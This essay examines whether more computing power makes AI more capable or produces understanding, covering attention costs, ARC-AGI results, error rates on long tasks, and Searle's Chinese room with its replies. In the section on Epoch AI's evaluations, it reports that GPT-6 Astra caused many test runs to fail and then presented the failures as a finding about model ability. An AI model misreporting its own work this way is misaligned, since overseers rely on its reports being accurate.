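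Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. The last column shows how long a single Rubin chip would take at its full FP8 rating, which no real job reaches.

| Length of text (tokens) | Cost of running the parameters (FLOP) | Cost of comparing pairs (FLOP) | Time on one Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 0.03 seconds |
| 128,000 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 seconds |
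| 1,000,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 83 seconds |
| 10,000,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.1 hours |

Comparing pairs of tokens takes little of the computation for a short document, but it takes more than everything else combined beyond about 107,000 tokens, a little below the median request in SemiAnalysis' AgentX sessions. Beyond a million tokens, ten times the computing power lets the model read only about three times as much text in the same time. A Rubin chip would run out of memory before a million tokens, because this model's key-value cache would take about 328 GB at that length and the chip has 288 GB.

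Developers can use more chips to handle longer texts, but this is expensive, and most have changed the attention method instead. Beam limits attention to windows of 512 tokens in five of every six layers, which cuts the number of pairs almost sixfold at 128,000 tokens. The sixth layer still compares every pair, so the computation still grows with the square of the length, from a lower base. DeepSeek introduced a form of sparse attention in its V3.2 model in 2025. A quick first comparison picks about 2,000 earlier tokens for each new one, and full attention runs only on those. A third approach, used in linear attention and in state-space models such as Mamba, replaces the list of earlier tokens with a running summary of fixed size. The computation then grows in proportion to the length, but the summary has to lose some information. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next used this method in three of every four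 layers and kept ordinary attention in the fourth. MiniMax built a model mostly on linear attention but returned to full attention for its successor, M2, because linear attention did worse on reasoning that had to connect several distant facts.

### Learning from few examples and learning on the job

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds what he calls world models. He thinks scaling up language models will not lead to human-level intelligence because text carries too little information about how the world works. His usual example is a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two million fibres of the optic nerves carry about one byte a second each, the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes alone. Reflection AI's 23.8 trillion training tokens come to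 about the same amount, but a model trained on them has not learned to clear a table, as the child has.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need a great many examples and become unreliable on cases unlike the ones they trained on, whereas a person can extract a rule from a few examples and apply it to any new case. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued that scaling would not solve this problem. He wants to combine networks with programs that manipulate symbols explicitly.

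More computing power answers part of LeCun's objection, because a developer with enough of it can train on video, which is far more plentiful than text. Language models have also become better at controlling robots than his argument suggests. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, more than twice GPT-6 Astra's score and higher than most systems built for robots, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic had not trained it on some of the tasks. This is modest evidence, though, because simulated tasks are much easier than working in a real kitchen.

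Learning on the job is the case where chips matter least. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so an assistant that makes a mistake on Monday can repeat it on Tuesday. Retraining the model every night would not take much arithmetic. If an office worker and the assistant exchanged a million tokens in a day, one training pass over them with a model like Beam would take 6 × 23.4 billion × 1 million ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about six minutes on one GB300 at the speed Reflection AI achieved. Storing and running a separate model for each user is harder. Each copy of Beam's parameters takes about 500 GB in an 8-bit format, and one user's requests cannot be batched with those of people using other copies, so most of the chip's computing capacity goes unused. Developers can avoid this by training a small add-on for each user and sharing the rest of the model.

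Developers cannot buy a way to add knowledge to a model without damaging what it has already learned. Networks that train on new material tend to lose old skills, a problem that researchers named catastrophic forgetting in the 1980s. Companies can counter this by mixing old data back in during one large planned training run, but doing so every night for every customer would take far more computing power than the six minutes. It would also produce millions of slightly different models that nobody had tested for safety. Current products instead keep notes, earlier reasoning and summaries of old conversations as text, which the model rereads each time. Learning on the job therefore depends on attention and lasts only as long as the notes do.

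### The ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new from very few examples. Each task has two to six pairs of small coloured grids that demonstrate a hidden rule, and the system has to apply the rule to a new grid. The rule changes from task to task, so memorising solutions helps little. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, uses the same format with harder rules, and the organisers' website presented it under the words "Scale is not enough". *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that the organisers confirmed that people with no training could solve every task.

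The annual competition on ARC-AGI-2 is a good test of method because it limits computing power. Entries run without internet access, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. The 2025 winner solved 24% at about 20 cents a task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25% and that three other teams also passed 85%. Chips cannot account for much of that gain on such a small budget.

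Some of it may still come from computing power that somebody else paid for. Chen's system uses open-source AI, according to the winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), and most good open models come from large training runs. Systems without such a model score lower. A 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Researchers at the consultancy Cognizant trained a similar one in about four hours on a single H100, and it solved roughly 76% of the older ARC-AGI-1 tasks but only 17% of ARC-AGI-2, as Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that uses no neural network and searches for short programs that reproduce the examples.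 It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $0.000035 each, and 31.53% in combination with the winning network of 2025. This gives some support to Marcus's hybrids, though pure networks have since scored far higher.

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of simple video games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score for each level compares the number of moves with those of the second-best of ten people who were playing for the first time:

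**score for a level = (person's moves ÷ model's moves)², at most 1**

A model that takes 100 moves where the person took 10 scores 1% rather than 10%, so trying everything earns almost nothing. People solved all 135 games. Every leading model scored below 1% at first, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In May, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* described what went wrong in 160 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 found that one button turned a bucket and another poured paint, but never found that it had to line up the bucket first. GPT-5.5 played a game about keys as if it were the arcade game Breakout.

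By December the test was close to saturated:

| Model | Date, 2026 | Standard setup | With the company's own settings for keeping earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.26% | |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% (about $10,000) | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% ($26,098) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
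| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

The dollar figures are for a whole run of the test. The July figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures from Faisal.

The two columns differ because of memory. In the standard setup that OpenAI complained about in July, the software discarded GPT-5.6's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. OpenAI turned on one setting that kept the reasoning and another that summarised old text instead of cutting it off. By OpenAI's measurement, these settings tripled the model's score. The 7.8% in the table is ARC Prize's official result, so dividing one July score by the other would overstate the gain. According to OpenAI's *How enabling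 two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 then finished all six levels of the painting game that had defeated Opus 4.7, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Chollet accepted this kind of setting, because any customer can use it for any task, but not software that people write for the test. With such software, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

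Using more computation per move can also raise a model's score while lowering the total cost of a run. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in the standard setup at several levels of effort, which set how much the model thinks before it acts. At medium effort it scored 38.6% and the run cost $48,090. At maximum effort it scored 62.7%, and the run cost $26,098 because the model needed fewer moves.

The remaining gap between 81% and 100% in the standard setup therefore comes mostly from how the software stores what the model has learned during a game. Closing it is an engineering problem that requires neither faster chips nor a new theory of intelligence. ARC Prize wrote in December 2025 that the field still needed new ideas to reach general intelligence. The next version of its benchmark, due in early 2027, will test whether models can invent ideas instead of finding hidden rules.

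### Long tasks, small errors and "The Illusion of Thinking"

LeCun has another argument that bears on reliability. If a model has a chance e of going wrong at each step, and a wrong step ruins the rest, then

**chance that all n steps are right = (1 − e)ⁿ**

The chance of completing a task without an error shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer, however small the error rate per step. At one error per thousand steps, a model gets through 255 steps without an error 77% of the time, 1,023 steps 36% of the time, and 4,095 steps less than 2% of the time.

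Those step counts are the number of moves that the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes with 8, 10 and 12 discs. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In June 2025 a team at Apple used it as one of four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues). The team made each puzzle harder in small steps and compared models that write long chains of thought, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking and DeepSeek R1, with versions that answer directly. Both kinds did well on the easiest puzzles, and the thinking models were clearly better on medium ones. Both collapsed on the hardest, and the thinking models failed every attempt at the Tower of Hanoi by about ten discs. They also wrote less near the point of collapse, although they had room to write more, and giving them the correct procedure in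 the prompt hardly helped. Marcus called the paper a possible knockout blow, noting that a program had solved the same puzzle in 1957.

The best-known reply came within days from Alex Lawsen, who listed an AI model as first author and later said it had begun as a joke. Two of its points are nevertheless correct. The Apple team had counted models as failing on some versions of another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river, even though those versions have no solution. And models that could not list tens of thousands of moves could write a short program that lists them. The reply also blamed the models' failures on the limit on how much they could write. That limit explains the failures on tall towers but not on the shorter ones where the collapse began. At about ten tokens a move, solving a ten-disc tower takes about 10,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000.

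*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by a group of Spanish researchers, repeated both disputed puzzles and found partial support for each side. When the river crossings were solvable, the models handled more than a hundred pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still began to fail at around eight discs, even when allowed to work in short stages. A small, constant error rate per move would produce this pattern without any sudden loss of reasoning, because each additional disc doubles the number of moves.

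If that is what happened, computing power can fix it. In November 2025 a group at Cognizant split a tower of 20 discs into single moves, 1,048,575 of them, and asked a small, cheap model for each move several times, until one answer was ahead by a set number of votes. The system finished without an error. If each vote is right with probability p and independent of the others, the chance that the right answer wins by reaching a lead of k votes is at least

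**1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)**

If p is 99%, a model that answers once per move has almost no chance of finishing a million moves. Having it answer repeatedly until one answer leads by three votes raises the chance to about 34%. A lead of four raises it to about 99% and takes roughly four answers per move, or four times as much computing. For a task like this, LeCun's formula describes what happens without such checking.

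Voting among several attempts fails when every attempt makes the same mistake. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a financial analysis test correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If its errors were random and equally likely on every question, it would answer about 91% correctly on a single attempt, and voting over a few more attempts would bring that close to 100%. If the errors were all on the same hard questions, extra attempts would change nothing. The figure alone doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

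More computing power can only partly stop models from inventing facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that nothing in a person's name predicts their birthday. If a birthday appears at most once in the training data, the model has to guess or say that it doesn't know. Larger models memorise more, so computing power reduces the number of such cases, but some facts are not in the data at all. The paper also attributes invented facts to scoring. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing is always the better strategy, and developers who train towards such tests get models that guess. Taking three points off for each wrong answer would make guessing worthwhile only above 75% confidence. Changing the scoring requires almost no extra computing power. A legal test that Astra also took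 moves towards such scoring by giving zero to any submission with an invented citation.

On real work, the larger problem now seems to be judgement. Epoch AI gave leading models tasks that its own staff do and held them to the same standards. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best two met 65% of the requirements, and that the models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as a finding about what the models could do. Apple's critics had accused its researchers of much the same mistake. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that newer models did not meet the standard either.

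Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, writes in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining gaps are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to tell what the user wanted. That is one writer's impression, but it fits Epoch AI's results. More computing power has not yet fixed this kind of error, which the strongest models of 2026 still make, and nobody has shown that a larger training run would.

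### The sceptics' predictions and the results of 2026

Marcus deserves credit for making predictions that can turn out wrong. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. These are seven of the ten:

| Task | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Largely done; AI systems now do it for long new proofs |
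| Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Done for ARC-AGI-3's small puzzle games |
| Write sound legal briefs without invented cases | Improving; tests now give invented citations a score of zero |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs from a plain description | Fable 5.2 wrote a working operating system, though not necessarily one without bugs |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human involvement | The proofs in mathematics are of that rank, with varying human involvement |
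| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | No sign of it |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No sign of it |

The sceptical view fails most clearly in mathematics. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A network that only repeated patterns from its training data could not have done that. Mowshowitz also says AI systems are still remarkably bad at writing. If that lasts another year, Marcus would need only one more failure to win the bet, even though he underestimated AI in the areas most people would have thought hardest.

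The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent's work on 240 real freelance projects, from design to data analysis, is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%, or six projects. Within thirteen months, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which would be about 99 projects. The low first score was therefore not evidence of a lasting limit, although Fable 5.2 still fell short on well over half of the projects.

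The leading companies rarely publish how much computing power their training runs use, so it is hard to say how much of this progress came from it. In Anthropic's own table, Claude Opus 5.5, a smaller model from the same autumn as Fable, scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, half of Fable's score. Anthropic presumably trained both models with similar methods, so if Fable's training took much more computing power, that probably explains much of the difference. Methods clearly mattered more in the ARC-AGI-2 competition, where the budget hardly changed, and in GPT-5.6's case, where different settings tripled its score. The newsletter writer Alberto Romero notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the same model scored at most 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the summer but over 90% on both earlier versions, so even a large jump in general ability did not by itself carry over to a new kind of task.

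Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the main new training method of these years, depends on chips because most of the hardware goes into producing attempts, as it did for Beam. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a test suite can mark millions of attempts without a person. These are also the fields where the sceptics' predictions have failed most badly. The same checker lets a finished model search for weeks and keep only what is correct, as long as someone pays for the search. No such program exists for a screenplay or a judgement about what a client really wants, so more chips would only produce more attempts that nobody can mark.

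## Whether computing power can produce understanding

Some philosophers and linguists think that a computer would understand nothing even if it answered every question correctly. Better test scores cannot answer them, because they object to the kind of thing a computer does. Applied to chips, the argument goes like this:

1. Better chips let a computer manipulate symbols faster, or manipulate more of them.
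2. Speed adds no new kind of process.
3. Manipulating symbols is not enough, by itself, for understanding.
4. Therefore better chips do not supply understanding.

The answer depends almost entirely on whether manipulating symbols is enough for understanding. If it is not enough for any program, running a program faster will not change that, and the remark about speed adds little. If it is enough, the right program might understand, and computing power would matter because finding and running that program may take a great deal of it.

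### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle responded to programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The programs could infer that he had not eaten it, although the story doesn't include this detail. Some AI researchers held that a computer running such a program literally understands the story, a view Searle called strong AI. He did not object to weak AI, which uses computers only as tools for studying the mind.

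Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and the rules, which identify symbols only by their shape, tell him which ones to pass back. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols are a story and some questions about it, and the ones he passes out are the answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand the stories either.

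In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), Searle turned the story into a short proof. He argued that programs only manipulate symbols by their shapes (syntax), while minds have contents that are about things (semantics). Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor guarantees it, so he concluded that running a program is not enough for having a mind. He also imagined reading the symbols in the room as chess moves while someone at the window reads them as stock-market predictions. The symbols have no meaning of their own, because nothing in the way he shuffles them makes one reading correct.

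Searle thought that hardware matters, whereas the strong AI view holds that the right program would produce a mind on any machine that could run it, even one built from old beer cans, wires and windmills. Searle held that brains cause minds through their particular biochemistry, and that any other system would need causal powers at least equal to theirs, just as an electric engine needs as much power as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast. He left open whether silicon could have the right powers, but ruled out that it could get them by running a program.

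On either side of this dispute, a chip's rated speed does not determine whether a computer understands. If Searle was right, the chip's physics might matter, but its FLOP/s would not. If strong AI is right, a program that understands on Nvidia's Rubin also understands on the 2016 P100, only more slowly.

### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. They defined meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and what the speaker intends to communicate. Their argument concerns language models, by which they meant any system trained only to predict strings of text.

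"Climbing towards NLU", a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, and illustrates this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers live on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how one of the islanders will reply. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in that islander's place. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander meets an angry bear and asks for help making a weapon from a couple of sticks. The octopus can't offer useful help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

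Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and got useless answers. Current chatbots give sensible ones, which counts against the example as a prediction about behaviour. One reason is that the octopus listened to two people chatting, whereas a model like Beam trained on trillions of tokens, many of them by people who had met or studied bears. Text on that scale carries far more information about the world than the example allows for. The chatbots' better answers do not refute the argument about meaning, since the models still have only text, and their advice about bears could come from patterns in other people's advice.

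Unlike Searle's argument, Bender and Koller's applies only to systems that learn from form alone. Developers now also train models on images, video, and whether programs the models write pass their tests. The octopus in the thought experiment might learn what "stick" refers to if it could see the beach. Training on video takes a great deal of computing power, so on Bender and Koller's premises, more chips could indirectly help a model learn meaning by making it possible to train on something other than words.

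### The whole room, and a room with a body

Proponents of the systems reply, the best-known answer to Searle, accept that the man understands no Chinese. They argue that he is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system, including the rule book, scratch paper and stock of symbols, does understand it. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules and symbols, do every calculation in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He added that if taking in and giving out information were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too, since it also processes information at some level of description.

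The memorising step is weaker than it looks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the philosopher Jack Copeland pointed out that parts of a person can do things that the person cannot. For example, modules in the brain solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though the catcher could not write them down. The philosopher David Cole asked what would happen if people outside put ordinary questions to the room in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not be Searle's, because they would not depend on his height, memories or opinions. If anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is somebody other than Searle, so his ignorance of Chinese does not show that nobody there understands it.

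That refutes the inference from "the man does not understand" to "nothing does". But Searle was right that it gives no positive reason to believe the system understands. The only evidence for a second mind in the room is that the answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers are evidence of understanding.

Other critics accept Searle's conclusion about the room and say that the computer needs a body. In the robot reply, the computer sits inside a robot with a television camera and working limbs, and its symbols get their meaning from seeing and handling things. Searle answered that these critics concede his main point by adding something to symbol manipulation. He also thought the addition would fail, because if he sat inside the robot, the camera's output would reach him as more meaningless symbols, and he would not know that some of the symbols he passed out moved the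 robot's legs.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that John Searle's Chinese room argument shows only that a man shuffling paper is the wrong kind of link between a symbol and the world, and that other links might work. Several theories of meaning hold that an internal state is about kiwis if the presence of kiwis causes it in the right way, whatever the system is made of. On such a theory, a camera, a chip and a robot arm could be enough. Nobody has specified "the right way" precisely enough to check a particular robot, so Fodor's reply leaves open the possibility that a machine could understand but doesn't establish it.

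### A magnet in a dark room

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland answered Searle in the same issue of Scientific American with *Could a Machine Think?* (1990). They agreed that the room understands no Chinese but rejected his proof. They thought that the statement "syntax is not sufficient for semantics" assumes what Searle set out to show and already carries 90% of the weight of his conclusion.

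They made the point with a parallel argument about light. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Imagine a critic who reasons that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces by themselves are not sufficient for luminance. To prove it, the critic pumps a magnet up and down in a dark room, and the room stays dark. The critic is wrong because the magnet does produce waves of the same kind as light, but it oscillates too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, for anyone to see them. The room looks dark because of the limits of the critic's eyes, and the critic's failure to imagine light that people can't see leads to the wrong conclusion about what light is.

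Searle replied that the two cases are not alike. Electromagnetic waves cause things to happen, so physicists could discover that they cause what we see as light. Formal symbols, he argued, can cause only the next step of the program, and there is nothing further to discover about them. Searle was willing to discuss the physical effects of the machine running the program, if the Churchlands meant those, but he said strong AI treats them as irrelevant.

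Searle's answer works against a program on paper, but a running program is a physical process. The philosopher David Chalmers mocked the step from one to the other by arguing that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe cannot be enough to make a cake. Searle said that his axiom is in a sense true by definition, because he defined formal symbols as ones without meaning. That definition cannot settle whether a working computer contains only formal symbols in that sense. The Churchlands win this exchange because Searle had the burden of proof and did not meet it, though they did not show, or claim to show, that computation produces understanding.

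The Churchlands also expected more from neural networks than from Schank's programs, because a network need not follow rules about symbols. Searle extended his Chinese room story to networks by imagining a gymnasium full of people who act as a network's units, none of whom knows Chinese. The Churchlands answered that no single neuron understands English either, and calculated that simulating the brain fairly this way would take at least 10¹⁴ people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths.

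Searle was clearly right that a serial machine can compute anything a parallel one can, given enough time. A person with a pencil could eventually do all the multiplications in one of today's language models, so being neural networks rather than rule-based programs does not by itself exempt these models from his argument.

### Whether speed matters

Llama 3 70B does about 140 billion operations for each token. A person doing one a second by hand, without sleeping, would take about 4,400 years to produce one token. An H100 takes about a fiftieth of a second, so it is roughly seven trillion times as fast. The person working by hand in John Searle's Chinese room is therefore very far from a working chatbot. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that intuitions about such slow work may be a poor guide to understanding, just as waving a magnet in a dark room is a poor guide to light. The magnet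 makes electromagnetic waves, but it moves too slowly to make visible ones.

Daniel Dennett went further and argued that speed is part of intelligence. In *Fast Thinking* (1987) he wrote that speed is "of the essence", because a creature that cannot work out what is happening in time to respond is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is. He imagined two machines running the same program, one of them built of beer cans and string and a million times slower than the other. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one could steer a body through the real world, and Dennett was willing to call only that one a mind.

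Daniel Dennett argued that a machine's speed matters relative to its surroundings, not because some mysterious property appears above a critical speed. If events outside slowed down by the same factor as the machine, its slowness would make no difference. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagreed that slowness rules out thought. If people met aliens who processed information a thousand times faster, this would not show that people fail to understand their own languages. Maudlin seems right about understanding a sentence, but acting on one does seem to depend on speed, as Dennett argued. For example, a robot that needs an hour to recognise a falling cup cannot catch it.

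Dennett concluded from this that only an organic brain would probably be fast enough, and said he would bet a considerable sum that anything as clever in real time as the robot C-3PO from *Star Wars* had one controlling it. He cited an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, around 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the day. One Rubin chip is rated at four times Sejnowski's figure in 16-bit arithmetic. Dennett warned that the estimate could be far too low if molecules inside each neuron also compute, so exceeding it proves little. Chatbots now converse in real time without an organic brain, but nobody has built a robot that moves around in the world like C-3PO.

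Faster chips also change which programs get built, because developers usually use them to train larger models, which compute different functions and can do things the older models could not. In Searle's terms, the man gets a different rule book and also works faster. Searle meant his argument to cover every rule book, so this does not refute him, but the claim that "speed adds no new kind of process" poorly describes what computing power has done for AI.

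### The giant lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass the Turing test without doing anything clever. In the test, a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by exchanging typed messages. The machine's makers write down every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour, and the machine finds one that matches the exchange so far and replies with its next line. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on the answers themselves.

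The computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered how large such a table would be in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He noted that people judge one another to be conscious after exchanging a limited amount of information, and he set a generous ceiling of 10²⁰ bits. The number of possible conversations under that ceiling is finite, so a table could in principle list them all with a reply to each. Some program can therefore pass the test, and anyone who thinks that computers never could must base the argument on the resources they would need.

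A lookup table of conversations would be impossibly large. If only ten continuations made sense at each point, a conversation of 200 tokens, about a minute of talk, could go 10²⁰⁰ different ways, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Each further token multiplies the table by ten, so it grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, while a transformer's work grows at most with the square of the length. Aaronson pointed out that a critic of AI could still claim that any program able to pass the Turing test must also grow exponentially. He knew of no compelling evidence for this, and later language models are strong evidence against it. Llama 3 70B takes up only 70 GB in FP8 and can talk at length about almost anything. It can't be looking up whole conversations, because nearly all the conversations it could have are not stored anywhere.

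Aaronson concluded that a program's efficiency is relevant to whether it understands. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) summarises his argument that a giant lookup table seems irrelevant to intelligence, but a compact and efficient program that passed the Turing test would need a different explanation. The natural explanation is that the program learns, reasons and forms abstract representations, as people do. On this view, the seemingly technical distinction between polynomial and exponential growth helps to separate having an ability from faking it.

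The 2021 paper objects that the room is impossible. A rule book in the form of a table would be far too large for a human to handle, and if the replies came much too slowly or too quickly, nobody outside would mistake the man for a Chinese speaker. This objection works against a table, but Searle allowed the rule book to be any program, including an efficient one. Searle could also answer Aaronson that an efficient program is still a program. Efficiency shows that a system has found structure in its subject, and whether that amounts to understanding depends on what "understanding" means.

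According to Aaronson's argument, a machine with unlimited memory could look up every answer in a table, so a program has to generalise only because memory is limited. More chips help to find a compact program, since training takes so much arithmetic. But if two systems give the same answers, the one that needs more resources is, by this standard, weaker evidence of understanding.

### Performance, internal models and conscious grasp

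Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several things:

| Sense of "understanding" | What it requires | What the Chinese room proves about it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Right answers and sensible actions over a wide range of cases | Nothing, because the room performs perfectly by assumption |
| Internal model | States inside the system that track the things its text is about, and that the system uses to answer | Nothing, because the rule book could contain such a model |
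| Conscious grasp | Awareness of what the words mean | The man lacks it for Chinese; whether anything else in the room has it stays open |

When Nvidia's Jensen Huang talks about understanding, he appears to mean the first of these, or a mixture of the first two. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes him as saying in 2024 that language models had learned to understand human language and "even some common sense". At a press session reproduced in Kowatek's *In the future, we will all manage our own AI agents*, he said that a new Nvidia model "understands the physical world", including friction, gravity and the fact that objects continue to exist when out of sight, in a way that language models did not. In March 2026, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, he said that he still believed in scaling laws, and that larger models with correspondingly more data produce "a smarter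 AI". Huang sells the chips, so his choice of words is weak evidence about minds. The claim that larger models trained on more data perform better has held up in most of the fields where tests exist, and Sutton's bitter lesson is also a claim about performance.

Searle's comparison of thinking with digestion is least convincing here. He wrote that a computer simulation of a stomach digests no pizza, so we should not expect a simulation of thinking to think. But simulating some activities amounts to doing them. A computer that simulates a person adding two numbers produces their sum, and one that simulates a mathematician can produce a valid proof, as several did in 2026. Thinking may be more like adding than digesting, at least when the product is an answer.

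### Looking for models inside the network

Experiments can partly settle whether a network contains a model of its subject. One of the clearest, *Emergent World Representations* (2022) by Kenneth Li and colleagues, used the board game Othello. They trained a small transformer on 20 million randomly generated games, each a list of moves such as "E3, D3, C4". The network never saw a board or the rules, yet it proposed an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time. When Li and colleagues left out of the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the network still did almost as well on those games, which it could not have memorised.

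Li and colleagues then trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to read the position of the discs from the first network's internal activity. The probe got fewer than 2% of the squares wrong, compared with about a quarter when it read an untrained network. A probe can find information that a network holds but never uses, so they also changed the first network's activity to match a board with one disc flipped. The network then chose moves that were legal on the altered board. It had built a model of the board from text alone and was using that model to choose moves.

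The octopus story seems to rule out this kind of result. But Othello has 64 squares and complete rules, and a list of moves determines the position, while everyday text describes the world much less completely. More training data also made a large difference. The same kind of network made illegal moves roughly 5% of the time when trained on only about 140,000 championship games, though those games also cover a narrower range of positions.

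A system can also perform well with an inaccurate model of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. It gave valid directions almost every time, but when they reconstructed the street map its answers implied, they found streets that do not exist, some of them passing over other streets. Closing 1% of the real streets cut its accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%, though a driver with an accurate map would have found a detour.

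The best-known evidence about a full-sized commercial model is in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The researchers built a more readable stand-in for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku and used it to trace how the model reached some of its answers. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated an internal representation of Texas and then one of Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with California's, the model answered Sacramento. The model was therefore combining two facts in sequence rather than recalling a memorized answer.

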